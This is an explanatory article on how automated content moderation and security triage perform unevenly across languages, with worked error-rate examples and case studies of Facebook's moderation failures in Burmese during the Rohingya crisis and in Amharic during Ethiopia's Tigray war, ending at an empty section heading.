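# Unequal accuracy across languages in AI content moderation and intelligence triage

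## How automated flagging works and how its errors are counted

Automated flagging uses software to pick out, from a large flow of messages, the few that a person or another program should act on. Social media companies use it to find posts that break their rules on hate speech, incitement, nudity or fraud. Police forces, border agencies and intelligence services use it to find messages worth an analyst's time. In both settings, the software makes more mistakes in some languages and dialects than in others. Speakers of a language the software handles poorly may have harmless posts removed, see threats left up, or both.

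An automated flagging system is built around a classifier, a program that scores how likely a text is to break a rule or match a target. Platforms have recently extended their classifiers to many more languages. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is phasing in AI systems that cover the languages of 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages, according to its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). A system covers a language if it returns verdicts on text in that language, regardless of how often they are right.

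### The path of a post

Software first identifies the language of a post. (For a video, it must transcribe the speech and read any on-screen text before doing this.) The language determines which classifier, word list or reviewer the post goes to, so a mistake here affects every later step. Some systems then translate the text, usually into English, because the classifier or reviewer works better in English. A model then scores the post. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a separate system that deletes the post, demotes it so that fewer people see it, or sends it to a reviewer.

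A system acts on a text when the text's score exceeds a threshold, and a platform can have several thresholds. According to Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020), software may remove a post outright when a violation is near-certain, while less certain cases join a queue for staff. The order of the queue depends on how fast a post is spreading, how severe the harm would be and how likely a violation is. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022) explains that automation also routes posts to reviewers with the right language skills, and that the reviewers' decisions become training data for the classifier.

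A classifier can treat languages differently before it scores anything. In *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, Subasi and Chudziak (2026) rebuilt a published classifier for TikTok videos and ran it on 790 clips, most of them Vietnamese or English. The classifier cut off each clip's text after 64 word pieces, the fragments into which a language model splits its input. The median share of text kept was 76% for English clips and 57% for Vietnamese ones, because Vietnamese needs more pieces for the same number of characters. Language detection gave no confident answer for 9.4% of the clips. It is unclear whether any of this changed a decision. They found no statistically significant gap in the final flags, but their test was weak because the group with no detected language held only 12 harmless clips, two of which the classifier flagged. They estimated that the test had about an 11% chance of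 detecting a gap of the size they observed.

### The same steps in security work

An agency can put intercepted messages, the contents of a seized phone or a visa applicant's posts through much the same sequence of language identification, translation and scoring. The last step is usually triage, which ranks items by score so that people review the highest-ranked first. Analysts read down the list until their time runs out, so staffing levels effectively set the score below which items go unread.

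A classifier can be useful for triage even if it is too inaccurate for automatic removal. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, found no threshold at which software could catch most hateful tweets without also flagging many harmless ones. But about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores, so a reviewer who started with the highest scores would reach them early. When one list mixes several languages, though, messages in a language that gets lower scores for the same content end up nearer the bottom.

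Errors also have different consequences on platforms and in security screening. When a platform flags something by mistake, someone loses a post or an account, but they can usually see the loss and appeal. In security screening, a mistaken flag can lead to questioning, a refused visa or an arrest, and the person may never learn which message caused it. If the screening misses a message, no analyst opens it, and the error may be discovered only if something happens later.

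### Counting the errors

A false positive is a harmless text that the system flags. A false negative, or miss, is a harmful text that it does not flag. On a platform, false positives lead to over-enforcement (acting on speech the rules allow), and misses lead to under-enforcement (failing to act on speech the rules forbid).

Raw counts of errors mean little without a total to divide them by, and the choice of total matters:

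- The **false-positive rate** is the share of harmless texts that the system flags.
- **Recall** is the share of harmful texts that it flags.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged texts that really are harmful.
- **Prevalence**, or the base rate, is the share of all texts that are harmful.

Suppose the classifier works better in language A than in language B. Each language has 100,000 posts, of which 1% break the rules, so each has 1,000 violating posts and 99,000 harmless ones.

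| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recall | 80% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 3% |
| Violating posts flagged | 800 | 500 |
| Violating posts missed | 200 | 500 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 990 | 2,970 |
| All flags | 1,790 | 3,470 |
| Precision | 45% | 14% |

Six out of seven flags in language B are wrong because the 3% false-positive rate applies to 99,000 harmless posts, while recall applies to only 1,000 violating ones. Speakers of language B lose three times as many harmless posts as speakers of language A, and two and a half times as many violating posts stay up.

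The general formula is:

precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

Prevalence has a large effect on precision. Tonneau and colleagues estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful, averaged over eight languages. At that prevalence, precision in language A would fall from 45% to 19% with no change in the classifier, and it falls much further for rarer targets such as planned attacks. Two languages with the same recall and false-positive rate can also differ in precision only because abuse is more common in one of them.

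The same quantities determine how many posts reviewers have to read. *HateDay* (2024), a study built on a representative day of tweets, calculates this number as recall × prevalence × total posts ÷ precision, which gives the table's 1,790 flags for language A and 3,470 for language B. Suppose each language has a team that can read 1,790 posts. The language A team reads every flagged post and confirms 800 violations. The language B team reads about half of its flagged posts, in no particular order, and finds about 258 violations.

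Overall accuracy, the share of all posts that a system gets right, shows almost none of this. It is 98.8% in language A and 96.5% in language B, while a program that never flagged anything would score 99%.

That idle program also has a false-positive rate of zero, so neither error rate means much alone. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) report a real example in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*. They ran a list of offensive words on Hindi test sentences written in Latin letters. The list's Hindi entries were in Devanagari, the language's usual script, so nothing matched. The list flagged 0% of the harmless sentences, the lowest false-positive rate of any language in the test, and missed 100% of the hateful ones. A program that flagged every post would have perfect recall but a false-positive rate of 100%.

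To measure these rates, someone who knows the language has to judge a sample of posts, including posts that the system left alone. Platforms' public counts of removals and appeals cannot replace that work. Davy reports in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that Meta's actions against nudity and sexual activity roughly doubled in late 2024, to 66.6 million in a quarter. Appeals stayed level, while successful appeals more than doubled. Some of the extra removals were probably mistakes, but the share is unknown because many people never appeal and some groups appeal less than others. If speakers of one language find the appeal form harder to use, their successful appeals will understate the errors made on their posts.

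Meta estimated in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that one to two of every ten removals in December 2024 were mistakes, excluding its actions against large spam attacks. That is a precision of 80 to 90%, which does not measure how much harmful content stayed up.

### Thresholds and calibration

Meta responded to that estimate partly by raising the thresholds of its automated systems. A higher threshold lets through more harmless posts, but also more harmful ones, so choosing a threshold means choosing which error to tolerate. Using the same threshold in every language sets the same trade-off only if a score means the same thing in every language. The usual test is calibration. A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match the actual rates of harm, so that about 70% of the texts it scores at 0.7 are harmful.

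The same comment can receive a different toxicity score in German than in English. Perspective API, a Google service widely used by publishers and researchers, rates the toxicity of comments from 0 to 1. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) machine-translated 10,000 German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions. The German version typically scored 0.085 higher. At the recommended threshold of 0.7, a moderator would have removed ten times as many tweets in German as in English. To check whether machine translation had softened the insults, they repeated the procedure with Italian tweets and found a difference close to zero. They could not find the cause because the system is closed. A shortage of data is an unlikely explanation, since German has plenty of digital text.

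These scores date from late 2023 and may not describe the later service, because Google updated the model without version numbers or notice (Hartmann and colleagues, 2026). The service closes on 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Sabadin and colleagues found the same fault in another toxicity classifier, which is openly available. Its typical score on harmless sentences was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, so with a threshold of 0.5, a typical harmless sentence passes in French and is flagged in Portuguese.

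Confidence scores can also be too low. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial classifiers on 1,000 digital-assistant requests, each in 51 languages. Requests were handled automatically only when the classifier's confidence reached 0.9, and the rest were left for a person. One OpenAI model handled 59% of the English requests automatically, 36% of the Swahili and 27% of the Javanese. Often its answer was right but its confidence was too low. For example, it correctly classified a question about the time in all three languages, with a confidence of 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese. These were requests such as setting alarms and playing music, so the figures do not carry over to hate speech. But a moderation system with the same pattern would remove some violating posts at once in English while similar posts in Javanese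 waited for a reviewer.

Setting a separate threshold for each language only partly reduces the gap in accuracy. When Yao and colleagues fitted each language's threshold to the same 5% error target, the share of requests the classifiers handled was still 17 to 19 percentage points higher in English than in the average other language. Moving a threshold changes how many texts lie above it, but doesn't correct a classifier that scores harmless texts above harmful ones. Fitting the thresholds also takes labelled examples in every language, which are scarcest for the languages with the worst errors.

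### Why accuracy differs by language

The standard explanation for unequal accuracy across languages is a shortage of data. A low-resource language has little digital text or labelled data for training AI, though it may have tens of millions of speakers. *Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, 2025) reports interviews with 22 specialists who build language tools or detect harmful content, mostly in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua. The specialists described faults at every stage of building a classifier, but their accounts don't include error rates.

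Developers often fill gaps in the data with old or translated text. Quechua specialists described collections built from outdated Bible translations and colonial-era writing, and Kenyan researchers found that Google Translate favoured an outdated form of Sheng, a mixture of Swahili and English. Such text lacks current slang, including insults, so a classifier trained on it has no examples to learn from. Translating posts during moderation is also risky. In the survey behind *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*, English-speaking reviewers who read Mandarin posts in translation judged their harmfulness differently from native speakers. Yao and colleagues, however, nearly closed the gap at the 0.9 threshold by translating each request into English. Simple requests, such as asking for the time, probably translate better than slurs.

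The people who label training examples can also introduce errors. One practitioner told Shahid and colleagues that a company had given Kenyan moderators posts in Swahili dialects they did not understand. Even competent labellers can disagree for good reason. The founder of a Swahili AI startup described a word that means "I could not recognize you" in the founder's region and "to neglect someone" in others, but the usual training method reduces both readings to a single label.

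Some errors come from the way people write. Code-switching, the mixing of two languages or scripts in one message, is common in much of the world, and language-identification tools handle it badly. They can mistake Tamil or Swahili in Latin letters for English, and they confuse Arabic, Persian and Urdu because the scripts overlap. Word structure also causes errors. Tamil builds long words from a root and many endings, and software that strips the endings can turn a word for nipples, common in sexual harassment, into the word for "sprout", which the classifier then misses. The opposite error, a false alarm, occurs when the Arabic phrase for "God is great" appears in training data mainly in news about terrorism, and the classifier treats an everyday expression of joy or grief as a threat.

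Reviewers could catch many of these mistakes, but they are also unevenly distributed across languages. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compares the number of moderators with the volume of posts in each language, using companies' disclosures under European Union law. Relative to post volume, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic together averaged 55% of English's moderator allocation on YouTube and 7.5% on Twitter/X. Reviewers' decisions also train the classifier, so a language with few reviewers produces few corrections for it to learn from, and the disadvantage persists in the next version.

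## Facebook and Burmese-language hate speech in Myanmar

Facebook's failure to detect hate speech in Burmese, the main language of Myanmar, is one of the best-documented cases of unequal moderation. From 2012 onward, users posted attacks in Burmese on Muslims, especially the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the west of the country. In August 2017 the army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove about 700,000 Rohingya out of Myanmar. Most of the known moderation errors were failures to detect hate speech, but Facebook also removed harmless posts when it tried to filter a common slur and when it misread Burmese sentences.

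### From 2012 to the violence of 2017

In 2012, clashes between Buddhists and Rohingya in Myanmar killed scores of people and displaced 140,000. Only 1.1% of the population used the internet that year. The government opened the phone market to competition in 2013, and the price of a SIM card fell from over $200 to as little as $2. Phone companies then let customers use Facebook without paying for data. Facebook had 7.3 million active users in Myanmar by 2015 and 18 million by 2018, according to Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018). Many of them used no other site. *Dangerous Speech, Anti-Muslim Violence, and Facebook in Myanmar* (Fink, 2018) describes how Buddhist ultranationalists used the platform to stoke fear of Muslims and how officials reinforced the same narratives there.

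Facebook was warned about hate speech in Myanmar as early as November 2013, when Aela Callan, a documentary filmmaker, met one of its vice presidents to discuss the problem. In 2014 activists showed the company a Burmese page whose title promised genocide against Muslims, and Facebook took the page down. That July, a false rumour of rape spread on Facebook and elsewhere and set off riots in Mandalay that killed two men. The government briefly blocked the site. Chris Tun, a consultant who arranged talks between the government and Facebook, told Reuters that the company could not deal with Burmese text: "We had to translate it into English for them."

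UN investigators later examined 10,000 posts on 43 Facebook pages from July to December 2017. They concluded that coordinated hate campaigns had dehumanised the Rohingya before and during the army's operation, according to Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026). In 2018, Facebook admitted in *Update on Myanmar* (Su, 2018) that it had been "too slow" to prevent misinformation and hate. Three months later, it accepted in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (Warofka, 2018) that before 2018 it had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence.

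### Reviewers and automated detection

In 2014 Facebook had one reviewer who spoke Burmese, a contractor in Dublin. A second started in early 2015, and there were about four by the end of that year, or one for every 1.8 million users. Other posts from Myanmar went to English speakers in Manila. One of them told Reuters that when possible hate speech came up in a language the team could not read, they said so and left it to Facebook. The number of Burmese speakers passed 60 in June 2018 and reached 99 that November, more than a year after the army's campaign began.

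Reviewers who spoke Burmese still made mistakes. In one case, activists reported a photograph of an aid worker with a caption calling him a traitor to the nation. Facebook found no violation. After six weeks of complaints, an employee explained that the reviewer had assessed the photograph but not the caption.

Facebook has not given a clear starting date for automated detection in Burmese. Its earliest published figure covers the last quarter of 2017, after most of the refugees had fled. This figure is the proactive rate, the share of removed hate speech that Facebook found before any user reported it. The numbers for 2018 come from Su and Warofka, and those for 2020 come from a statement Facebook made before that year's election in Myanmar.

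| Period | Found before a user report | Items of hate speech acted on |
|---|---:|---:|
| October–December 2017 | 13% | not published |
| April–June 2018 | 52% | not published |
| July–September 2018 | 63% | about 64,000 |
| January–March 2020 | 83% | 51,000 |
| April–June 2020 | 97.8% | 280,000 |

The proactive rate leaves out posts that nobody found, so it does not measure recall. If Facebook removed only 100 of 10,000 hateful posts in Myanmar and found 63 of those itself, the rate would still be 63%. The rate also rises when users report less, and Su noted that reports in Burmese were rare. The jump to 280,000 removals in 2020 suggests that the software was finding far more hate speech, but Facebook did not publish how many of those removals were mistakes.

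In August 2018, when the proactive rate was already above 50%, Reuters and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, found more than 1,000 posts, comments and images attacking Rohingya or other Muslims. Some had been online for six years. Facebook agreed that all the examples the reporters sent broke its rules, and removed them. Facebook had therefore missed a lot of hate speech, but the share it missed can't be estimated from this collection because the reporters searched for abuse rather than drawing a random sample.

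### Why software struggled with Burmese

The most unusual obstacle was the way phones in Myanmar stored text. Computers store each letter or sign as a number called a code point, and Unicode is the international standard for these numbers. The Zawgyi font used the same range of numbers in a different way. According to Su, over 90% of the country's phones used Zawgyi.

The vowel sign ေ appears on screen to the left of its consonant. Unicode stores the consonant first, while Zawgyi text normally stores the vowel first. A reader with the right font sees the same word either way, but a program comparing the stored numbers finds two different strings. Zawgyi also has several code points for some characters and accepts some signs in more than one order, so one document can store the same word in several forms. A classifier trained on one form may not recognise the others.

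Engineers had to identify whether each post was in Zawgyi or Unicode before they could convert it. They could not tell from a single character, because the two encodings share their code points. Facebook's *Integrating autoconversion* describes the solution, which built on an open-source Google library. A model trained on posts of known encoding estimates whether a sequence of code points is more likely to be Zawgyi or Unicode. The estimate is less reliable for short texts, including many comments. From about late 2018, Facebook converted all Burmese text to Unicode before its classifiers scored it.

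Zawgyi also made it harder for people to report abuse. Facebook's reporting tools were in English until about 2015, and when a Burmese version arrived, phones with Zawgyi could not display its Unicode text properly. Reviewers mainly checked posts that users had reported, so fewer reports also meant less training data for the classifier.

Even after Burmese text is converted to Unicode, a program still has to work out where each word begins and ends, because Burmese has no spaces between words, only optional ones between phrases. Developers usually train such programs on text that people have divided into words by hand, and little of this existed in Burmese. Burmese text paired with English translations was also scarce, a shortage that came up in interviews for the *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), which Facebook commissioned from BSR, a non-profit consultancy.

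The shortage was visible in Facebook's translation feature. Reuters tried it on a post that urged readers to kill every "kalar" (a slur for Muslims) they saw in Myanmar. The English version read, "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar." Facebook replied that it used a different system to detect hate speech, so the error does not prove that that system misclassified the post. But an English-speaking reviewer who relied on the translation would have had no reason to remove the post. Facebook switched off Burmese translation soon after Reuters published its article. The feature was back by January 2020, when it translated the name of China's president, Xi Jinping, as an obscenity. Facebook said the name was missing from its Burmese data and the system had guessed.

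Zawgyi has since become less common, and Facebook has ended part of its support for the encoding. A petition update by Saw Aung Myin (2025) reproduces an announcement that Facebook and Messenger would no longer convert text between the two encodings for readers. The update is a weak source, and it does not cover the separate conversion before classification.

### Harmless posts removed

"Kalar" is an old word for people of South Asian origin that is also used as a slur, and it forms part of everyday Burmese words such as *kalar htaing* (chair), *kalar oat* (camel) and *kalar pae* (split peas). In 2017 Facebook began removing posts that contained the slur, and users soon complained that it was also removing posts about food, furniture and the ban itself. A filter that searches for a string of letters in unsegmented text will make this mistake. In June 2017 Richard Allan, a Facebook vice president,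 acknowledged the problem and wrote that the company meant to remove the word only where it attacked a person or group, and that it had since corrected the error.

Yet the same word appeared in many of the posts Reuters found on the site 14 months later. Facebook had deleted the slur where it was harmless and left it up in calls for murder. The company published no error rates for the filter, so nobody outside it knows how often either error happened.

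Some of the wrongly removed posts came from Rohingya users. In September 2017, activists told the Daily Beast, an American news site, that Facebook was deleting their posts about killings and suspending their profiles. Posts depicting atrocities can break rules on graphic violence even when they are meant as documentation. BSR listed such removals among the risks in Myanmar but rated the consequences of wrongful removal as less severe than those of missed incitement. Most of the local people it consulted were also more worried about violence than about excessive removals.

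The Oversight Board, which Facebook created to review its moderation decisions, decided both of its Myanmar cases on the basis of translation. The first concerned a post from October 2020. Its author contrasted Muslims' violent reactions to cartoons of the Prophet Muhammad with their silence on China's treatment of the Uyghurs, a Muslim minority. Facebook translated one line as a claim that something was wrong with Muslims "psychologically" and removed the post as hate speech. The Board's translators read the line as a comment on the mindset of Muslim men and did not consider the wording derogatory or violent. In January 2021 the Board, which read the post as a criticism of inconsistency, ordered Facebook to restore it.

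In the second case, a user posted in April 2021 about how to cut off money to the army, which had seized power that February. The post contained an obscenity followed by *ta-yote*, a word that can mean either China or the Chinese. Facebook's rules protected people of a nationality but not states. Its reviewers took the word to mean the people and removed the post. The Board's translators took it to mean the state, which fitted the rest of the text, and the Board overturned the removal in August 2021. The post had been viewed about half a million times, and no user had reported it. The Board also asked Facebook to give reviewers its internal instructions in the language they review. In both cases the mistake affected political speech, though two cases cannot establish how common such misreadings are.

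### What the inquiries concluded

The UN Human Rights Council set up a Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar in 2017. The Mission interviewed 875 victims and witnesses and studied satellite images, documents and videos. In 2018 it called for the investigation and prosecution of senior generals for genocide. It described Facebook as a "useful instrument" for people spreading hate, and the company's response as slow and ineffective. Its evidence included a post threatening a human rights defender, which the Mission reported four times through Facebook's ordinary tool. Each time, Facebook replied that the post broke no rule. The Mission did not try to measure how much violence Facebook had caused, but asked for an independent examination of that question. It regretted that the company could not supply figures for Myanmar.

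BSR, which later also reviewed Facebook's moderation in Arabic and Hebrew, consulted about 60 people during two visits to Myanmar and interviewed Facebook staff. It stressed that its work was not an audit and that it had not tested how well Facebook enforced its policies. It therefore had no error rates for Burmese, and it recommended that Facebook publish enforcement figures for Myanmar.

BSR based its main conclusion on a distinction in the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. A company that causes or contributes to a harm should help to remedy it. A company whose product is only linked to the harm should use its influence to reduce it, but need not provide a remedy itself. BSR placed Facebook in the "linked" category for hate speech, reasoning that users had written the posts, but found that Facebook did contribute to the harm when it removed posts by mistake. On this reasoning,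 hate speech that Facebook fails to remove is the act of the user who posted it, and only wrongful removals are Facebook's own acts. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), a legal commentary, called the assessment "anodyne" and contrasted it with the UN Mission's closer scrutiny.

Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) reached the opposite conclusion on responsibility, finding that Facebook had substantially contributed to the harm and owed the Rohingya a remedy because its algorithms had actively promoted hateful posts. Promoting hateful posts is a different failure from not detecting them. A recommendation system chooses what to show each user largely by predicting what they will click on, share or comment on, and it can do so without interpreting any Burmese. Each failure can occur without the other, as when the system spreads a hostile post that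 breaks no rule, or a classifier misses a hateful post that hardly anyone sees. The failures also compound each other when limits on a post's spread depend on detection. In November 2018 Facebook began limiting the spread of violent and dehumanising comments while reviewers checked them, but only if its software had flagged them.

Amnesty's evidence came from interviews with Rohingya refugees and others, and from internal documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee. The documents include staff research linking the company's recommendation systems to the growth of extremist groups, mostly outside Myanmar. According to the most specific document on Myanmar, from 2020, over 70% of the views of a video of Wirathu, a nationalist monk whom Facebook had banned in 2018, came from automatic suggestions after other videos. This is good evidence that the system could promote anti-Muslim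 figures to Burmese users. It does not show how much of the audience for hate speech in 2017 came from recommendations, and only Meta has the data to find out. In 2025 and 2026, Human Rights Myanmar spent months trying to measure amplification but gave up because the platforms disclosed too little.

Meta's public reply to Amnesty did not address the claim about algorithms. Rafael Frankel, a policy director for the region, said the company supported efforts to hold the army accountable and had voluntarily given data to UN investigators and to The Gambia, which has accused Myanmar of genocide at the International Court of Justice.

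### Lawsuits

Rohingya refugees sued Meta in California in December 2021 for more than $150 billion. They argued that Facebook's design had promoted hatred and that the company had failed to remove it. American law shields platforms from most claims over what their users post, so the refugees asked the court to apply the law of Myanmar if Meta relied on that protection. A federal judge dismissed the case because the refugees had filed it too late, and they appealed. Lawyers in London also notified the company of a planned claim on behalf of refugees outside the United States.

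Refugee youth groups in Bangladesh asked Meta to pay for a $1 million education project. Meta declined, and the groups complained to the US office that handles disputes under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. In January 2025 Maung Sawyeddollah, a Rohingya activist, asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate whether Meta had misled investors about its role. The genocide case at the International Court of Justice, which held hearings on the merits in January 2026, is against Myanmar, so the court cannot rule against Meta in that case.

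### Moderation in 2025 and 2026

In the most recent test, the campaign group Human Rights Myanmar collected 232 hateful Facebook posts between August 2025 and July 2026. It included a post only if international human rights law would justify or require restricting it, a standard the group considers stricter than Facebook's rules. More than half of the posts attacked the Rohingya. The group monitored each post for a month, reported those still online and appealed when Facebook rejected the report.

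| Stage | Posts removed | Posts still online |
|---|---:|---:|
| After one month, before any report by the group | 132 | 100 |
| After the group's reports | 3 | 97 |
| After its appeals | 13 | 84 |

The 57% that disappeared in the first month is not an estimate of Facebook's recall. Some users may have deleted their own posts, which would make the figure too high, but the sample also missed any post that Facebook removed before the group could find it, which makes the figure too low. The group also left out the most dangerous posts because it reported them at once. It found posts through keyword searches, recommendations and referrals, so they do not represent all Burmese hate speech, and it did not look for harmless posts that Facebook had removed.

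Facebook accepted 3 of 100 reports, rejected 89 and never answered the other 8. Most rejections came exactly 96 or 120 hours after the report, and most rejections of appeals came after exactly 156 hours. Decisions to remove a post followed no such pattern. Human Rights Myanmar suspects that some reports expired in a queue without anyone assessing them, but batch processing could also explain the timing.

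Few of the posts contained language that a word list or classifier for threats would catch. About 75% mocked a group's identity or used slurs, 61% accused a whole group of crimes, and many did both. Only 1% openly called for imminent violence, although this share would be somewhat higher if the group that collected the posts had kept those it reported immediately.

Meta had meanwhile reduced automated enforcement worldwide. In January 2025 it announced that it would focus its software on illegal and severe violations to make fewer mistaken removals. Its removals for hateful conduct fell from 12.2 million in the second half of 2024 to 2.5 million in the second half of 2025, and the proactive rate dropped from 95% to between 66% and 74%. These figures are global, and Meta does not publish the Burmese share, so there is no way to tell whether the policy spared more harmless posts in Myanmar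 or mainly left more hate speech online.

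## Facebook and Ethiopian languages during the Tigray war

Three years after the Rohingya fled Myanmar, Facebook again could not read much of the hate speech in a country at war. In November 2020 fighting broke out between Ethiopia's federal government and the forces of the northern region of Tigray. The war may have killed as many as 600,000 civilians before a truce in November 2022. Fewer than a tenth of Ethiopians used Facebook, but it was an important source of news because the country's media hardly covered the conflict areas. Politicians and activists used it to portray Tigrayans in general as agents of the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), the party that ran the region.

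Ethiopians speak about 85 languages. Amharic, the working language of the federal government, and Oromo are among the most widely spoken, and Tigrinya is the main language of Tigray. Posts attacking Tigrayans were often in Amharic, so Tigrayans' safety depended partly on how well Facebook moderated posts in a language other than their own.

### Which languages had a classifier

Facebook had no hate speech classifier for Ethiopia in 2020, according to Amnesty International's *A Death Sentence for My Father* (2023), which draws on internal documents that Frances Haugen leaked in 2021. The documents also show that Facebook's automatic removal system could not read the local script. In 2020, the company acknowledged that it had too little moderation capacity in Amharic and that language barriers kept Ethiopians from reporting posts, according to the news site Rest of World.

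In early 2021, when the war had already begun, Facebook listed Amharic and Oromo among more than a dozen languages in which it would expand automated detection by mid-year. A 2021 document described the risk of violence in Ethiopia as "dire" and rated the company's capacity to deal with inciting posts there at zero out of three.

Facebook (2021) announced in June that its software was now detecting hate speech in Amharic and Oromo, but it mentioned only human review for Tigrinya. Five months later, *An Update on Our Longstanding Work to Protect People in Ethiopia*, by company directors Ndegwa and Smith (2021), listed the same two languages for automated detection and four for human review.

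| Language | Classifier in 2020 | Classifier in 2021 | Human review by November 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | No | Yes, by June | Yes |
| Oromo | No | Yes, by June | Yes |
| Tigrinya | No | None announced | Yes |
| Somali | No | None announced | Yes |

A case before the Oversight Board shows that Facebook had an Amharic classifier, which flagged a post in July 2021. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Facebook’s Content Moderation Failures in Ethiopia* is therefore wrong about Amharic when it says the company still had no hate speech classifier for the country in late 2021. The International Crisis Group, which researches armed conflicts, read the leaked documents as showing that the software could not adequately detect harmful posts in Amharic or Oromo. This could be true even though the Amharic classifier existed, since it may have worked badly.

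Facebook reported removing 87,000 pieces of hate speech in Ethiopia between March 2020 and March 2021, 89% of them before any user reported them. From May to October 2021, Meta acted on more than 92,000 pieces across Facebook and Instagram, 98% of them before a user report. As in Myanmar, these percentages exclude hate speech that nobody found. The 89% figure is also hard to explain, because Facebook had no classifier for Ethiopian languages for much of that year. The figures cover the whole country and Meta did not break them down by language, so they may include posts in English or Arabic. Facebook may also have found some posts using lists of slurs.

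### What happened to flagged posts

A July 2021 Facebook post alleged that Tigrayan civilians had helped the TPLF rape and loot in Raya Kobo, a town in the Amhara region. According to the Oversight Board's *Alleged crimes in Raya Kobo*, Facebook's classifier gave the post a low score, well below the threshold for automatic removal. Facebook sent it to a reviewer because it samples posts with both low and high scores to improve the classifier.

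Two Amharic-speaking reviewers, one after the other, judged the post to be hate speech. After the Board took the case, Meta decided that they had been wrong and restored the post. The Board then ordered its removal under a different rule, as an unverifiable rumour that could lead to violence. Nearly 5,000 people had seen the post during the one day it was online, and some had called for revenge in the comments. The disagreement did not come from a lack of Amharic speakers. Such decisions would give a classifier contradictory training labels for the same kind of post.

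Another post, from a page that described itself as the Tigray government's communications bureau, told federal soldiers to surrender or die. According to Meta, users reported the post and software flagged it, but it stayed up after the first review. The company removed it only after its crisis team flagged it again. In a later group of Ethiopian cases, the Oversight Board criticised Meta for the opposite error, applying its ban on dangerous organisations to posts that did not refer to any banned group.

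Global Witness, a campaign group, tested Facebook's detection of hate speech in 2022. It submitted as adverts 12 of the worst examples of Amharic hate speech that had appeared on Facebook, divided equally among attacks on Amhara, Oromo and Tigrayan people. Facebook approved them. Meta said it should not have approved the adverts, but it approved two more a week later, the NZ Herald reported. Facebook had already removed most of the 12 as posts, so its advert check missed material the company knew to be hateful. Twelve extreme examples are too few to estimate recall, and adverts may go through different checks from ordinary posts.

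Even when Facebook's staff found dangerous accounts, the company did not always act. The Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper, described a leaked report from March 2021 in which an internal team had traced a network promoting violence on behalf of the Fano militia. The team recommended removing all of the network's accounts, but every one was still active in November.

### The killing of Meareg Amare

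Meareg Amare was a Tigrayan chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University, in the Amhara region. On 9 October 2021 an anonymous Facebook page with over 50,000 followers posted his photograph and claimed he was hiding at the university after committing abuses. The next day it named his neighbourhood and accused him of helping with a massacre and with TPLF attacks. Commenters called him a snake, and some asked why people were writing about him instead of going to his house.

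His son, Abrham Meareg, repeatedly reported the posts through Facebook's reporting tool from 14 October. On 3 November a group of men followed the professor home and shot him. They threatened bystanders who tried to help, and he lay dying in the street for seven hours. Facebook first answered Abrham's reports on 11 November. According to Abrham, one of the posts was still circulating in December 2022.

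Facebook received the reports 20 days before Meareg died, so faster human review could have helped, as could a better classifier. About 25 people in Nairobi, working for the contractor Sama, reviewed Ethiopian posts for Facebook in Amharic, Oromo and Tigrinya. Former moderators said that managers expected a decision every 50 to 55 seconds. One who handled Ethiopian posts told Amnesty International that Facebook could take months to reply when reviewers flagged a new term of abuse.

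The rules also mattered, since a post can accuse a named man of crimes without containing a slur or a threat. Six days after the killing, Ndegwa and Smith wrote that Meta had temporarily extended its rules in Ethiopia to cover claims that individuals were spies, traitors or informants.

The evidence that the posts led to the killing is second-hand. Neighbours told Abrham that the attackers kept referring to the Facebook post. Police told Meareg's widow that the men had called him "junta", a term for Tigrayans that also appeared in the comments.

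### The lawsuit in Kenya

Abrham Meareg sued Meta in Kenya's High Court on 14 December 2022. His co-claimants are Fisseha Tekle, an Amnesty employee whom Facebook users had falsely called a TPLF agent, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation. They argue that Facebook's algorithms spread incitement and that the company employed too few moderators. They want changes to its recommendations, more moderators in Nairobi and two funds for victims, which the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) put at £1.8 billion in total.

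Meta first contested the court's power to hear the case. Global Freedom of Expression's *Tekle Fisseha Mengistu and Katiba Institute and 1 Others vs Global Witness* (2025) summarises its arguments: the harm took place outside Kenya, the victims were not Kenyan, Kenya's constitution does not apply abroad, and Meta had no staff or infrastructure in Kenya. Meta also relied on Facebook's terms of service, which send disputes to American courts.

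On 3 April 2025 the High Court rejected these arguments. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) explains that the court held it had jurisdiction because Facebook posts were being reviewed in Nairobi when the claimants filed their petition. Sama stopped that work three months later. The court also found the issues important enough for a panel of several judges, but did not decide whether Meta was liable. The claimants have since applied to add new evidence, and the court scheduled Meta's objections for 12 November 2026, by which time the truce in Tigray had collapsed.

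### Amnesty's findings and Meta's answer

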